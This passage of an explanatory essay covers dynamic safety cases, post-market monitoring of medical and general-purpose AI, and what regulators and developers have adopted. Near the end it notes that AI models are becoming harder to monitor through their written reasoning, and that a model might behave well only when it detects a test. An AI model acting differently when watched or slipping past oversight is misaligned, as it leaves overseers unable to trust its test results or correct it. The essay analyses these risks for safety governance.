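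The reporting categories suit broken devices better than software that gradually becomes less accurate. Suppose a program misses 10% of tumours when a hospital buys it, and 20% after the hospital changes its scanners. Half of the misses now result from the change, but each one looks just like the misses the hospital had already accepted, so no doctor sees a malfunction to report. The hospital would find the problem only by measuring the share of all tumours that the program misses.

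*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and found that 43 were recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. For 22 of the 43, it found no matching report in FDA's database or in safety notices from 18 European countries, so public reports gave no warning for about half of the recalled devices, although matching by name may have missed some reports. The most common problems among recalled devices involved how people used them, which a company cannot find by testing the software alone.

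Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they check at least some of it after introducing it, but fewer check all or most of it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, finds that direct evidence about monitoring in live use is still limited. The FDA's position is not final either. Its 2025 draft guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, says manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

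Medicine therefore has a better procedure for approving updates than driving does, but its monitoring is too patchy to show reliably when an update is needed or whether it worked.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a short version of the change plan. Under Article 43, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The documents must also explain how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements.

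Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes splitting this work into three parts for medical AI. Technical monitoring would cover changes in the input data, clinical monitoring would cover missed diagnoses and how often doctors override the software, and organisational monitoring would cover staff training and unapproved uses.

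Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year.

### Dynamic safety cases for general-purpose models

Medical regulators are also beginning to deal with more general systems. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). The models behind such devices can also write software, give legal advice or operate a computer.

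*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) applies methods from driverless cars to the most capable of these models. It combines safety performance indicators with *checkable safety arguments*, which developers write so that software can test whether they still match the system. Developers may have to revise the safety case when the model's capabilities or surroundings change, or when people learn something new about the risk. As in earlier dynamic safety cases, software finds the affected claims and people decide what to do.

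Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to enable serious cyberattacks. In an invented example, a developer claims that its model cannot help an unskilled person break into a well-defended network. The indicator is the number of hacking exercises the model solves out of 100, and the threshold is 20. Before release, the model solves 8. Six months later, somebody publishes a program that lets the model try several approaches and check its own work, and it now solves 27. The claim has failed, although nobody has changed the model. The developer must restrict access or build a new argument with different evidence, perhaps that its safeguards block dangerous requests.

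An argument that an AI model is safe because it is unable to cause harm becomes weaker as the model improves, so an ordinary upgrade can invalidate it. In a car's safety case, by contrast, a better pedestrian detector usually strengthens the argument. The demonstration used a template instead of a deployed model's record, so it shows how to connect indicators to claims but not whether the indicators would give a warning in time.

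Lee and colleagues build on this proposal and also want to link claims to live measurements. They warn that testers often lack an agreed set of right answers and so compare the model with whatever people used before. That comparison shows only that the model is no worse than an older system or a human process, which may never have had a formal safety assessment.

### What developers and governments have adopted

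Developers and governments have adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days.

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet them. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their models after release and to update their risk report if they have reason to believe something has seriously undermined the report's reasoning. This condition is similar to the trigger in a dynamic safety case, except that the developer judges when it applies. Neither the code nor the Californian law requires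 an automatic link between an indicator and a claim.

Self-assessment is a weakness here too. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated how fast AI research at the company was accelerating. Faster progress makes a safety case go out of date sooner. If the pace doubles, a review every six months has to cover as much change as a yearly review did before. Developers should therefore add a review whenever test scores rise by a set amount, and let outsiders check their estimates of progress.

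### What does not carry over from cars

BMW can restrict its system to motorway traffic jams, and the FDA requires planned changes to stay within a device's intended use. A general-purpose model has neither limit. The same model may answer questions about tax and chemistry and operate somebody's email account. Testers cannot sample these uses the way they sample roads and weather, and users keep inventing new uses.

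New versions can also have abilities that nobody planned. In FDA's example of the intensive-care monitor, retraining unexpectedly enabled the software to predict emergencies, and the company has to apply again before it can claim this ability. A similar rule would offer little protection against a chatbot that had become good at finding security flaws, because users could exploit the ability whether or not the developer advertised it.

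Harm is also harder to count. A crash involves a known car at a known place, but if a fraudster uses a model to write a convincing letter, the victim will probably never know that a model wrote it, and the developer may see only a request for a polite letter. Counting is useless for the most severe harms because, by the reasoning behind the distance formula, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per century.

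AI models also have fewer reliable observation points. The water heater's cut-off has its own thermometer, but people who oversee an AI model often rely on reasoning that the model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the most capable models are getting harder to oversee, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning.

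Corrections may not reach every copy of an AI model either. Waymo can update its whole fleet in two weeks, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

### What would have to be added?

Burton and McDermid excluded artificial general intelligence because it would raise "a raft of open issues" that need more research and public debate. To extend their model to today's general-purpose systems, developers and regulators would need at least:

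- *Limits enforced from outside.* Separate software can restrict which tools, files and accounts a model may use. This is a partial substitute for an operational design domain, since it limits the model's actions but not the harm people can do with its advice.
- *Tests tied to capability.* Developers would repeat the tests after a change to the model or its tools, and when somebody finds a way to get more out of an existing model. The tests would have to look for abilities that the developer never intended.
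- *Independent observers.* Outside evaluators would need a right to see internal data, and records of what a model did should come from the computers it used instead of from its own account.
- *A way to withdraw.* Developers would keep an earlier version ready and be able to switch off the new one. Before publishing weights, they would need a safety case that does not rely on later corrections.
- *Evidence about goals.* Developers would have to show that a model pursues the goals they intended, including in situations they did not test.

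Evidence about a model's goals is probably the hardest to obtain. If a developer tests whether a model follows its instructions in 10,000 cases, a model that shares the developer's goals could pass them all, but so could one that behaves well only when it detects a test.
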